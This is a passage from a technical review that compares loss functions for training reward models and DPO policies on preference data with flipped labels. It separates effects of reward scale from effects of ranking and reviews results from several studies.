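An extra unit of true reward adds 0.80 to the fitted gap when the true gap is near zero, 0.53 when it is 2 and only 0.14 when it is 4. Retuning β cannot undo this uneven compression. Compared with a policy trained on the true rewards, one trained on smoothed rewards changes less on prompts where one response is clearly better and, after retuning, slightly more on prompts where the responses are close. Label flips at a rate of 0.1 would compress the gaps in the same way.

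Within one prompt, the compressed gaps also conflict with each other, as margins do after flips. If responses A, B and C have true rewards of 4, 2 and 0, the smoothed loss favours gaps of 1.42 for A–B and B–C, which add up to 2.83, but 2.05 for A–C. Training settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs the annotators saw:

| Pairs in the data | Fitted gap between A and B | Fitted gap between A and C |
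|---|---|---|
| Only A–B and B–C | 1.42 | 2.83 |
| All three equally often | 1.22 | 2.43 |
| 90% A–C, the rest split evenly | 1.04 | 2.08 |

Training on close comparisons therefore preserves more of the overall reward range than training on lopsided ones, even with the same responses and smoothing weight. In this symmetrical example, the responses stay in the right order and B stays halfway between the others. With less regular sampling, the compromise can reverse the order of two close responses, as in the earlier example where the plain loss on flipped labels ranked B above A.

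Preference datasets often contain no such triangles. Aouad and colleagues, for example, drew 600 responses per prompt and split them into 300 pairs, so each response appeared only once. The conflict then arises indirectly, because the network scores similar responses in different pairs with the same parameters.

### The pull of extreme responses

Flattening large reward gaps could help if the reward model's most extreme scores are also its least reliable. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues this with an example of two responses, the first of which beats a reference response 99% of the time and the second 99.9%. Their rewards differ by 2.31, so at β = 1 the policy raises the odds of the second over the first about tenfold. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference between the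 two responses, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably.

The team's remedy transforms the reward model's output before policy training, without changing the model itself. The new reward is log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reward of the reference response. It levels off as r rises above r_ref and is nearly linear when r is well below r_ref. For the two responses in the example, the tenfold increase becomes a factor of 1.01.

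Smoothing with α = 0.1 would give a factor of 1.08 if annotators compared each response only with the reference, and 4.8 if they compared the two responses only with each other. The transformation gives the same result whichever pairs are in the data.

Smoothing also flattens differences among bad responses, which is riskier. Suppose a response loses to the reference response 99% of the time. At β = 1, the original rewards cut the policy's odds of producing it rather than the reference response to about one hundredth of their initial value, and the transformed rewards cut them to one fiftieth. Smoothed rewards cut them only to about one eighth. If the bad response is dangerous, this substantially weakens the protection against it. Lowering β to compensate would also increase the effect of every other reward difference.

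Experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues suggest that compressing rewards can improve a policy in ways that multiplying them by a constant can't. They trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data, then trained policies with PPO at many values of the KL coefficient. At every KL distance from the starting model, policies trained on the transformed rewards had higher win rates than those trained on the original ones, according to a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2. These policies also relied less on list formatting and advice to consult a professional, both of which the reward models overvalued.

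Since the transformation preserves the order of responses to each prompt, the improvement must come from the changed gaps between their rewards. It depended on the reference point where the flattening began. For helpfulness, the team set this at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt. Using zero for every prompt gave worse results than not transforming the rewards. Label smoothing has no such reference point, and the team added no flips, so the experiment supports the general idea of compression more than smoothing.

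### A reward model trained on corrupted labels

Flipped labels shrink the reward scale, which can hide a change in ranking. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a random 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models for one epoch with the plain loss. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

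According to curves fitted to the results, the average test margin halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy changed much less. For DeBERTa, it dropped by 0.9 points at a flip rate of 10%, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. It fell to about chance only at 50%, a drop of 17.4 points.

The formula for flips predicts part of this. If a model matched the vote share of every pair, its average margin would halve by the time the flip rate reached 25%, but the order of the responses would stay the same at any rate below 50%. DeBERTa's margins fit this prediction, but Gemma's shrank less than predicted, so something besides averaging must have affected the size of its rewards.

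At a flip rate of 10%, DeBERTa ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on unaltered labels. This share rose to 20% at a flip rate of 30% and to 44% at 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points at the 10% flip rate, so about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two models trained on the same labels with different random seeds would also disagree on some pairs, so flips need not account for the full 11%.

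Some of the reordering followed response length. The correlation between length and reward was 0.16 without added flips and 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. At 50%, the labels contain no information about quality, but the rank correlation was 0.39. The model still tended to rank longer responses higher, and changing β would not correct that.

The DeBERTa and Gemma corruption results led Wu to run a best-of-n test on 200 prompts, each with 64 responses from another model, Gemma-3n-E4B. Reward models from each corruption level chose among the responses, and a reward model trained on the unaltered labels judged the choices. When the selecting model was trained with no added flips, choosing the best of 64 raised the score from the judging model by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was about zero at 50%. The selecting models' own scores rose with n at every corruption level, including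 50%, because the maximum of a larger set of scores is higher even if the scores are meaningless.

Zero gain is expected at a 50% flip rate, where the labels carry no information, so it mainly confirms that the test works. The smaller gains at lower flip rates are more informative. Best-of-n ignores reward scale, so these gains are smaller because the models rank responses less well. But the judge learned from the same dataset and probably shares some of the selecting models' biases, including the one towards length.

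Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu suggests that small-margin pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns. The result is hard to explain, because reversing a small-margin pair barely changes its preference probability. It also seems to conflict with Bukharin and colleagues, who found that reversing the clearest comparisons severely hurt the performance of simulated robots. Wu's finding needs replication before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check.

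Neither the average margin nor accuracy is enough to judge a reward model. Multiplying its rewards by ten makes the margins ten times larger without making the model better, and a halved margin might be a harmless change of scale. Scale doesn't affect accuracy, but accuracy counts every test pair equally, whereas best-of-64 depends on how the model ranks the few responses it scores highest.

### Separating scale from ranking

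Comparisons between losses can separate these effects. In the table, "uneven compression" means any change to the sizes of reward gaps that preserves the order of responses to each prompt but doesn't multiply every gap by the same factor.

| Comparison | Can a constant factor change the result? | Can uneven compression? | Can a change in ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | No | No | Yes |
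| Best-of-n | No | No | Yes |
| Policies trained at one fixed β | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Policies matched on KL distance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Policies trained with β retuned for each loss | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers often compare losses at a single β, which mixes all three effects. Nishimori and colleagues, for example, used β = 0.1 for every loss in their language-model experiments. Those losses produce margins of very different sizes, so some of the differences between the resulting policies could come from scale.

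Tang and colleagues show how much retuning can matter. On a summarization task with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, they trained policies with six losses, including the plain loss, the squared loss and the bounded Savage loss, 1/(1 + exp(Δ))². They tried a range of β values for each loss and evaluated the policies throughout training. The curves of win rate against KL distance looked similar for all six losses, peaking at about the same height and distance. But the best β was around 1 for the squared loss and its truncated variant, and around 10 for most of the others. Comparing all six at either value would have made some losses look worse than they were.

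In a second test, PaLM 2 compared 2,000 summaries. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss. These experiments did not include label smoothing or added flips. They suggest that on ordinary preference data, anyone who claims that a new loss does more than change the scale should have to show it.

Best-of-n tests can reveal bad rankings that a stronger KL penalty would hide. Yang and colleagues labelled 20,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that stood in for true preferences, trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those pairs, and used them to select the best of up to 405 responses. With Mistral-7B as the base, the responses chosen by the plain reward model stopped improving and then got worse at high n, although the scores it gave them kept rising. Reward scale cannot explain this decline, because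 best-of-n selection depends only on how responses are ranked. The team's method, which also trains the reward model to generate text, reached a true score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the plain model.

After the team flipped 25% of the labels, most of the reward models did worse under both best-of-n and PPO, but the team's own model still reached a score above 1.0. Adding a margin and using ensembles of reward models also helped in their experiments. The team had used label smoothing as a baseline for accuracy, but they do not discuss how it performed in these tests.

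Reweighting a fixed pool of responses takes less compute to compare reward models at equal KL distance. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts and weighted each response in proportion to exp(r/β). This approximates the best policy for any β without further training, and the KL distance and true reward are easy to calculate on the pool. They also ran best-of-n on the same responses. For n = 8,192, the usual formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a KL distance of about 8.

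They used the method to compare reward models trained on noiseless labels with ones trained on labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry model, with the same starting weights and order of comparisons. Under both procedures and with both kinds of label, the highest true reward grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, though the fit was somewhat looser with the Bradley–Terry labels. Differences in scale could not affect the best-of-n results because they picked the best n for each reward model. They flipped no labels and used only the plain loss, but the same method would work for smoothed or corrected losses on flipped labels.

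The most direct control for smoothing would be a plain reward model whose rewards are multiplied by a constant, chosen so that its policy ends up at the same KL distance as the smoothed model's policy. Temperature scaling also multiplies rewards by a constant, but it chooses the constant to improve calibration, so the two policies may still end up at different KL distances. If the rescaled plain model produces an equally good policy, smoothing helped only by changing the reward scale. If the smoothed model's policy is still better, best-of-n sampling can show whether the smoothed model ranks responses better, and compressing the plain model's rewards without reordering them can show whether flatter extremes are enough to produce the improvement. No published study of label smoothing appears to have used the rescaled control.

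## Experiments on policy quality

Four studies each train with several of these losses on the same noisy labels and compare the resulting responses. Reward scale can't affect the best-of-20 tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues, because they depend only on how the reward model orders responses. The same is most likely true of their reinforcement learning runs. The PPO test by Chowdhury and colleagues and all the DPO comparisons mix the effects of scale and ranking, because nobody retuned the KL coefficient β for each loss.

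### Separate reward models

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, a score between 0 and 1. The model wrote four continuations of each opening, which gives six pairs, and the team kept the pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. They labelled the higher-scoring review in each pair as better, then flipped 40% of the labels at random. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs for about 1.6 epochs, then used PPO to train policies against those reward models.

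The mean true reward was 0.78 with the plain loss, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the backward correction. It was 0.99 with the plain loss on clean labels. Judging by the standard deviations, nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so these figures are roughly the shares of positive reviews.

Reward scale alone is unlikely to explain this order. Smoothing gives smaller margins than the plain loss and the backward correction gives larger ones, yet both did better. If quality rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point, the plain loss should not come last, because its scale is between the other two. Chance is harder to rule out, because the team appears to have run each method once. In their DPO runs on the same data, the plain loss scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so a gap of 0.09 between two single runs is weak evidence of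 a real difference.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. For each of 1,000 test prompts, a model fine-tuned on good responses wrote 20 candidates and the reward model picked one. GPT-5 then judged whether the pick was better than the fine-tuned model's default response. Most tests used TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels flipped. The UltraFeedback tests had no added flips. The table gives win rates in percent. The first four rows are averages over the three flip rates.

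| Base model and data | Plain loss | Smoothing | Backward correction | Forward correction (URM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HH-RLHF | 76.0 | 75.6 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, TL;DR | 75.0 | 75.7 | 74.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, HH-RLHF | 54.3 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, TL;DR | 73.6 | 74.5 | 71.7 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 68.9 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, UltraFeedback | 54.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 | 64.6 |

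Over both datasets, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 75.5% with the plain loss, 75.7% with smoothing, 75.7% with the backward correction and 79.4% with the URM loss. Qwen-3-1.7B averaged 63.9%, 65.0%, 65.9% and 70.1%, in the same order.

Smoothing did better than the plain loss in 10 of the 14 tests, but the gains were small and may come from tuning. The team tried three smoothing weights in each test, while the plain loss has no equivalent setting. If they picked the best weight by its win rate on the test prompts, luck alone could raise that win rate by up to about a point, since a win rate on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On UltraFeedback, smoothing did worse than the plain loss for both models, despite the extra tuning.

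The backward correction beat the plain loss in seven tests, tied in one and lost in six. On UltraFeedback it lost by 5.3 points with Llama and won by 9.6 with Qwen, and sampling error on the test prompts can't explain differences that large. The team trained every reward model for three epochs. The backward correction has no lower bound, so it encourages memorizing labels more than the other losses do, and results may vary a lot between runs.

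The URM loss beat the plain loss in all 14 tests. Its largest gain came with Qwen on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. In that test, responses chosen with the plain reward model were worse than the default response, beating it only 43.9% of the time, while those chosen with the URM model beat it 58.2% of the time.

These gains probably do not come from an accurate estimate of the flip rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried three values of a, the assumed flip rate divided by one minus that rate: 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They correspond to flip rates of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.44, even for data with no added flips. In the running example, all three push the best margin to infinity. At a = 0.8, which the team recommends as a default for the rescaled version, a label pulls with a force of

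0.2 · σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) / (σ(Δ) + 0.8σ(−Δ)).

The denominator always lies between 0.8 and 1, so this is the gradient of the sigmoid loss multiplied by a number between 0.2 and 0.25. The winning loss was therefore close to a symmetric loss. It discards most information about the strength of preferences, which does not hurt performance in a best-of-n test.

The team also trained Qwen-3-1.7B on HH-RLHF with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that draws several responses to each prompt and scores each against the others. With the plain reward model, the policies beat the fine-tuned model 55.0%, 54.0% and 48.5% of the time at flip rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. With the URM loss, they beat it 60.3%, 58.7% and 56.5% of the time.

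GRPO normally subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The team drew only two responses per prompt, so this calculation always gives the same two numbers, one positive and one negative, and only the order of the rewards matters, not the gap between them. If they used the standard form, the gains of 5 to 8 points must come from better ranking. They did not test smoothing or the backward correction this way.

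### DPO

Conservative DPO (cDPO) is DPO with the smoothed loss, and robust DPO (rDPO) is DPO with the backward correction. Scores can be compared only within a row of the table, because the opponents and judges differ between rows. The first row gives the mean true reward, the second gives the improvement over the starting model's win rate, and the rest give win rates in percent. Rows that cover several flip rates show the average.

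| Test | Flips added | β | Epochs | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Another loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues, IMDb | 40% | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.90 (SLiC) |
| Chowdhury and colleagues, HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | none | 0.1 | – | 45.8 | 39.2 | 51.2 | – |
| Nishimori and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 20–40% | 0.1 | 1 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 83.5 (sigmoid) |
| Nishimori and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 20–40% | 0.1 | 1 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 56.6 | 62.3 (sigmoid) |
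| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 0–40% | 0.1 or 0.5 | 3 | 71.4 | 70.7 | 84.7 | 85.9 (UDPO) |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, Qwen-3-1.7B | 0–40% | 0.1 or 0.5 | 3 | 65.9 | 63.6 | 74.5 | 79.4 (UDPO) |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.1 | 3 | 65.4 | 63.1 | 72.1 | 74.3 (UDPO) |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues, UltraFeedback, Qwen-3-8B | none | 0.1 | 3 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 58.3 | 60.6 (UDPO) |
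| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 10–30% | 0.01 | 1 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 30.4 | 39.3 (RW-DPO) |
| Luo and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 10–30% | 0.01 | 2 | 40.7 | 36.8 | 45.3 | 54.1 (RW-DPO) |

Smoothing does worse than plain DPO in every row. It looked harmless or slightly helpful in the best-of-20 tests, which Wang, Liu and colleagues ran with the same data, flip rates and two small base models. On Llama-3.2-3B, smoothing raised the average by 0.2 points in best-of-20 and lowered it by 0.7 in DPO. On Qwen-3-1.7B, it raised the average by 1.0 in best-of-20 and lowered it by 2.3 in DPO. This is what we would expect if smoothing mainly shrinks margins, because smaller margins keep a DPO policy closer to the reference model but do not affect best-of-n.

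Staying close to the reference model was probably a disadvantage in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and scored each policy by how often it beat plain DPO trained for two epochs on unflipped labels. Plain DPO trained for one epoch on unflipped labels won only 37.8% of the time. The policies were still improving as they moved away from the reference model, so a loss that slowed this movement would have fallen behind regardless of how it handled wrong labels. A lower β might have recovered some of the win rate lost to smoothing, but the study used 0.01 throughout.

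Chowdhury and colleagues found the same order on HH-RLHF with GPT-2 Large, where rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 24.3%, DPO by 22.2% and cDPO by 18.3%. They chose an assumed flip rate of 0.1 because it gave rDPO the best accuracy on held-out pairs, then used it for cDPO without a separate search. This favours rDPO, but it probably doesn't account for the size of the gaps on the larger Llama-2-7B.

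Nishimori and colleagues found no benefit from rDPO's backward correction, although they gave it the exact rate of added flips. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs for one epoch and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the helpfulness of its responses with that of reference responses. On UltraFeedback at 40% flips, DPO won 55.5% of comparisons, cDPO 54.4%, rDPO 55.2% and the sigmoid loss 60.7%.

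With no flips, cDPO and rDPO are the same loss as DPO, so their win rates should differ only by chance. The three win rates were 60.3%, 60.2% and 60.4%, which suggests that differences of several points are unlikely to be chance. The sigmoid loss reached 63.3% on the same unflipped labels, 3.0 points above DPO, and its lead was 5.2 points at 40% flips. More than half of that lead was therefore present before the team added any flips. The lead without flips could come from wrong labels already in UltraFeedback or from a reward scale that suits β = 0.1 better.

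The rDPO result needs some caution. At a flip rate of 0.4, the backward correction gives almost the same gradient on every pair. Its magnitude with respect to the margin is 2.73 at a margin of −1 and 2.27 at a margin of 1, a ratio of 1.2, compared with 2.7 for the plain loss and 1 for the sigmoid loss. This suggests that rDPO should behave more like the sigmoid loss than like DPO, but its win rates stayed close to DPO's. The paper's appendix prints the rDPO formula with the wrong sign on its second term, which would turn it into label smoothing multiplied by a constant.

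The misprint may not have affected the experiment. The appendix also swaps the two weights in the cDPO formula, which would train the policy to prefer the worse response when no labels are flipped. But cDPO matched DPO in that setting, so the code must differ from at least one printed formula.

In the experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, rDPO gained 13.3 points over DPO on Llama-3.2-3B and 8.6 on Qwen-3-1.7B. Much of this gain does not depend on the added label flips. On TL;DR with unaltered labels, rDPO raised Llama's win rate from 72.2% to 85.9%, and IPO, which does not assume a flip rate, reached 86.5%.

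UDPO, the DPO version of the URM loss, had the best average for each model, with Dr. DPO slightly behind on the two small ones. On UltraFeedback, however, Dr. DPO scored 65.8% with Llama and 56.5% with Qwen, within half a point of plain DPO. One possible reason is that training code splits batches across processors. Dr. DPO weights the pairs in a batch against each other, so for a batch of one pair its formula reduces to the plain loss. Training 8-billion-parameter models often requires very small batches on each processor, which would remove most of the method's effect.

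Human annotators agreed with GPT-5 in a small check. On 100 HH-RLHF prompts, three annotators compared responses from Qwen-3-1.7B policies trained with 40% of preference labels flipped. They preferred DPO's responses to the fine-tuned model's 62.6% of the time and UDPO's 67.6% of the time. GPT-5's rates on the same prompts were 62.0% and 71.0%. With only 100 prompts, the five-point gap in the human ratings is at most weak evidence that UDPO is better than DPO.

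### Reliability-weighted DPO and PLC-DPO

The highest scores in the study by Luo and colleagues came from two methods that treat each pair separately. Their own method, reliability-weighted DPO (RW-DPO), gives every pair a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its recorded label as

wσ(Δ) + (1 − w)σ(−Δ).

Like FA-DPO, this method applies the forward correction with a separate flip rate for each pair, here 1 − w. Setting w = 1 gives the usual DPO loss for that pair, and w = 0 reverses its label. If w were free to vary, the method could treat any label as flipped, so it adds a penalty for moving w below 1. It divides all margins by a measure of their spread and leaves w at exactly 1 unless the label contradicts the model by more than a cut-off, set to 0.85 standard deviations in the language-model runs. The penalty stops growing once w is small enough, so in principle the method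 can reverse a strongly contradicted label for a finite penalty.

With the settings used in the language-model runs, RW-DPO could not reverse a label. The weight of the most suspicious pairs could fall only to 0.54, and at that weight a label near a margin of zero has only about 8% of its normal effect. RW-DPO therefore worked much like the bounded losses, nearly ignoring labels that strongly contradict the model.

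Cho and colleagues introduced the other method, PLC-DPO, in 2026. It uses a pair's margin to estimate the chances that the label is correct, that it is flipped, and that the pair is a tie, and it combines a separate loss for each case. The table gives win rates after two epochs against DPO trained on unflipped labels. The judge was a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

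| Flips added | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 36.6% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 29.9% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

The quality of policies trained with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO held steady as the flip rate rose, whereas it declined with cDPO and rDPO, even though those methods were given the true rate. The evidence that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO succeeded by identifying mislabeled pairs is weak. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 0.3, 51% of its total correction fell on flipped pairs, compared with 30% for PLC-DPO, whose policies were just as good. Random correction would also put 30% on flipped pairs. Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's figures from the finished model, so more of its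 correction may have fallen on flipped pairs earlier in training.

Both methods also helped without added label flips. After one epoch on unaltered labels, RW-DPO won 48.8% of comparisons with the two-epoch DPO policies and PLC-DPO won 48.5%, compared with 37.8% for one-epoch DPO. One epoch of either method therefore worked about as well as two epochs of DPO. This may be because UltraFeedback already contains many wrong labels, but discounting contradictory pairs also makes margins grow faster and moves the policy further in the same number of steps, which could explain the gain too. Running plain DPO with a lower β or for more epochs would help to separate these explanations.

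Ranking the methods by accuracy on held-out pairs nearly reversed their ranking by win rate. After two epochs, averaged over the three flip rates, the implicit reward ordered 66.2% of clean test pairs correctly with cDPO, 65.2% with DPO, 64.6% with rDPO, 63.0% with RW-DPO and 62.4% with PLC-DPO. FA-DPO's large lead over robust DPO in *When Human Preferences Flip* was also in implicit-reward accuracy, so it may not carry over to the quality of generated responses.

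### Flips that depend on the pair

People probably make more mistakes on close comparisons. To imitate this, Wang, Liu and colleagues scored HH-RLHF pairs with a plain reward model and flipped labels more often where the two scores were similar, with average flip rates of 0.2 and 0.4. In best-of-20 tests with Qwen-3-1.7B, the win rates at these two flip rates were 56.8% and 46.0% with the plain loss, 58.0% and 48.2% with the backward correction, and 59.5% and 54.6% with the URM loss. For DPO, they were 68.7% and 56.4% with the plain loss, 73.3% and 63.7% with rDPO, and 77.9% and 68.0% with UDPO.

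The losses ranked in the same order as under uniform flips, and the plain reward model did about as well as before. This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroys the reward signal, but the designs differ because Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group.

Luo and colleagues compared kinds of label flip in simulations where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which let them measure two errors separately. The relative error between the fitted and true weights counts a wrong scale as an error, while the angle between them ignores scale and reflects only how the model ranks responses. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation labels, which developers rarely have.

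With random flips at rates from 0.1 to 0.4, the average relative error was 0.63 for the plain loss, 0.41 for the backward correction, 0.39 for the forward correction and 0.38 for RW-DPO. The angle hardly changed, at about 22 degrees for the plain loss and between 21 and 23 for every other method. In this setting, where the features follow a normal distribution, the corrections repaired the reward scale but barely changed the ranking. Retuning β could have produced much of the same improvement.

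The results differed when the team flipped labels only on obvious pairs, those with a true margin of at least 3.5 in absolute value. With 5% or 10% of all labels flipped this way, the angle was 8.6 degrees with the plain loss and 8.4 with the backward correction, but 5.3 with both the forward correction and RW-DPO. These last two losses give less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, while the backward correction gives them more. RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were right, much better than on the language model.

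### Why results for the backward correction differ

Differences in training length explain part of the disagreement. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, rDPO led DPO by 0.4 points after one epoch and by 4.6 after two. While margins are near zero, smoothing acts like a lower learning rate and the backward correction like a higher one. Common language-model optimizers such as AdamW cancel most of this difference because they divide each gradient by its recent size, so the choice of loss has little effect until margins have grown.

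The UDPO results fit this account. Wang, Liu and colleagues used AdamW, and rescaling their loss by a factor of 4 to 18 changed UDPO's average win rate by less than half a point on both small models.

Nishimori and colleagues saw no gain from rDPO after one epoch of training, while Wang, Liu and colleagues saw a large gain after three. Chowdhury and colleagues trained for only 1.6 epochs on IMDb. But their learning rate was 0.001, 200 times that of Nishimori and colleagues, so margins probably grew quickly.

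The gain from rDPO may also depend on β, which Wang, Liu and colleagues fixed at 0.1 for HH-RLHF and 0.5 for TL;DR. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average gain was 8.7 points on HH-RLHF and 17.9 on TL;DR. On Qwen-3-1.7B, it was 6.0 and 11.0. The larger gains at the higher β are consistent with plain DPO having stayed too close to the reference model, and the backward correction having let it move further by enlarging margins. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two datasets differ in other ways.

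The best-of-20 results also suggest that most of rDPO's gain on the two small base models probably came from larger margins at a fixed β. On the same data and models, the backward correction improved the best-of-20 average by 0.2 points for Llama and 2.0 for Qwen, compared with 13.3 and 8.6 in DPO. The URM loss improved the best-of-20 average by 3.9 and 6.2 points, so the test could detect better ranking. The results for the larger models on UltraFeedback fit this explanation less well, because the backward correction helped Qwen-3-8B more in best-of-20 than in DPO.

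The studies also set the assumed flip rate differently. Nishimori and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used the rate of flips they had added, while Wang, Liu and colleagues searched over 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in every test, including those with no added flips. If a tenth of the original labels were already wrong, flipping another 20% at random would bring the total rate to 0.26. Correcting for 0.2 would then give a margin of 1.52 in the running example instead of 2.20. That is still well above the plain loss's margin, so assuming too low a flip rate can't explain a complete lack of benefit.

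The gains are hard to compare because the studies used different judges and opponents. In the study by Nishimori and colleagues, plain DPO beat the reference responses on HH-RLHF 84.5% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. Luo and colleagues used another DPO policy as the opponent, which makes small differences easier to detect. However, their judge was a reward model, which may have biases that a person would not share.

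Each team also tested its own loss, which had the best average in that team's study, though RW-DPO led PLC-DPO by only 0.1 points. The backward correction had the best results in the paper that introduced it and mixed results as a baseline elsewhere. Smoothing was a baseline in all four studies, so no team had a reason to tune β or the training length for it.
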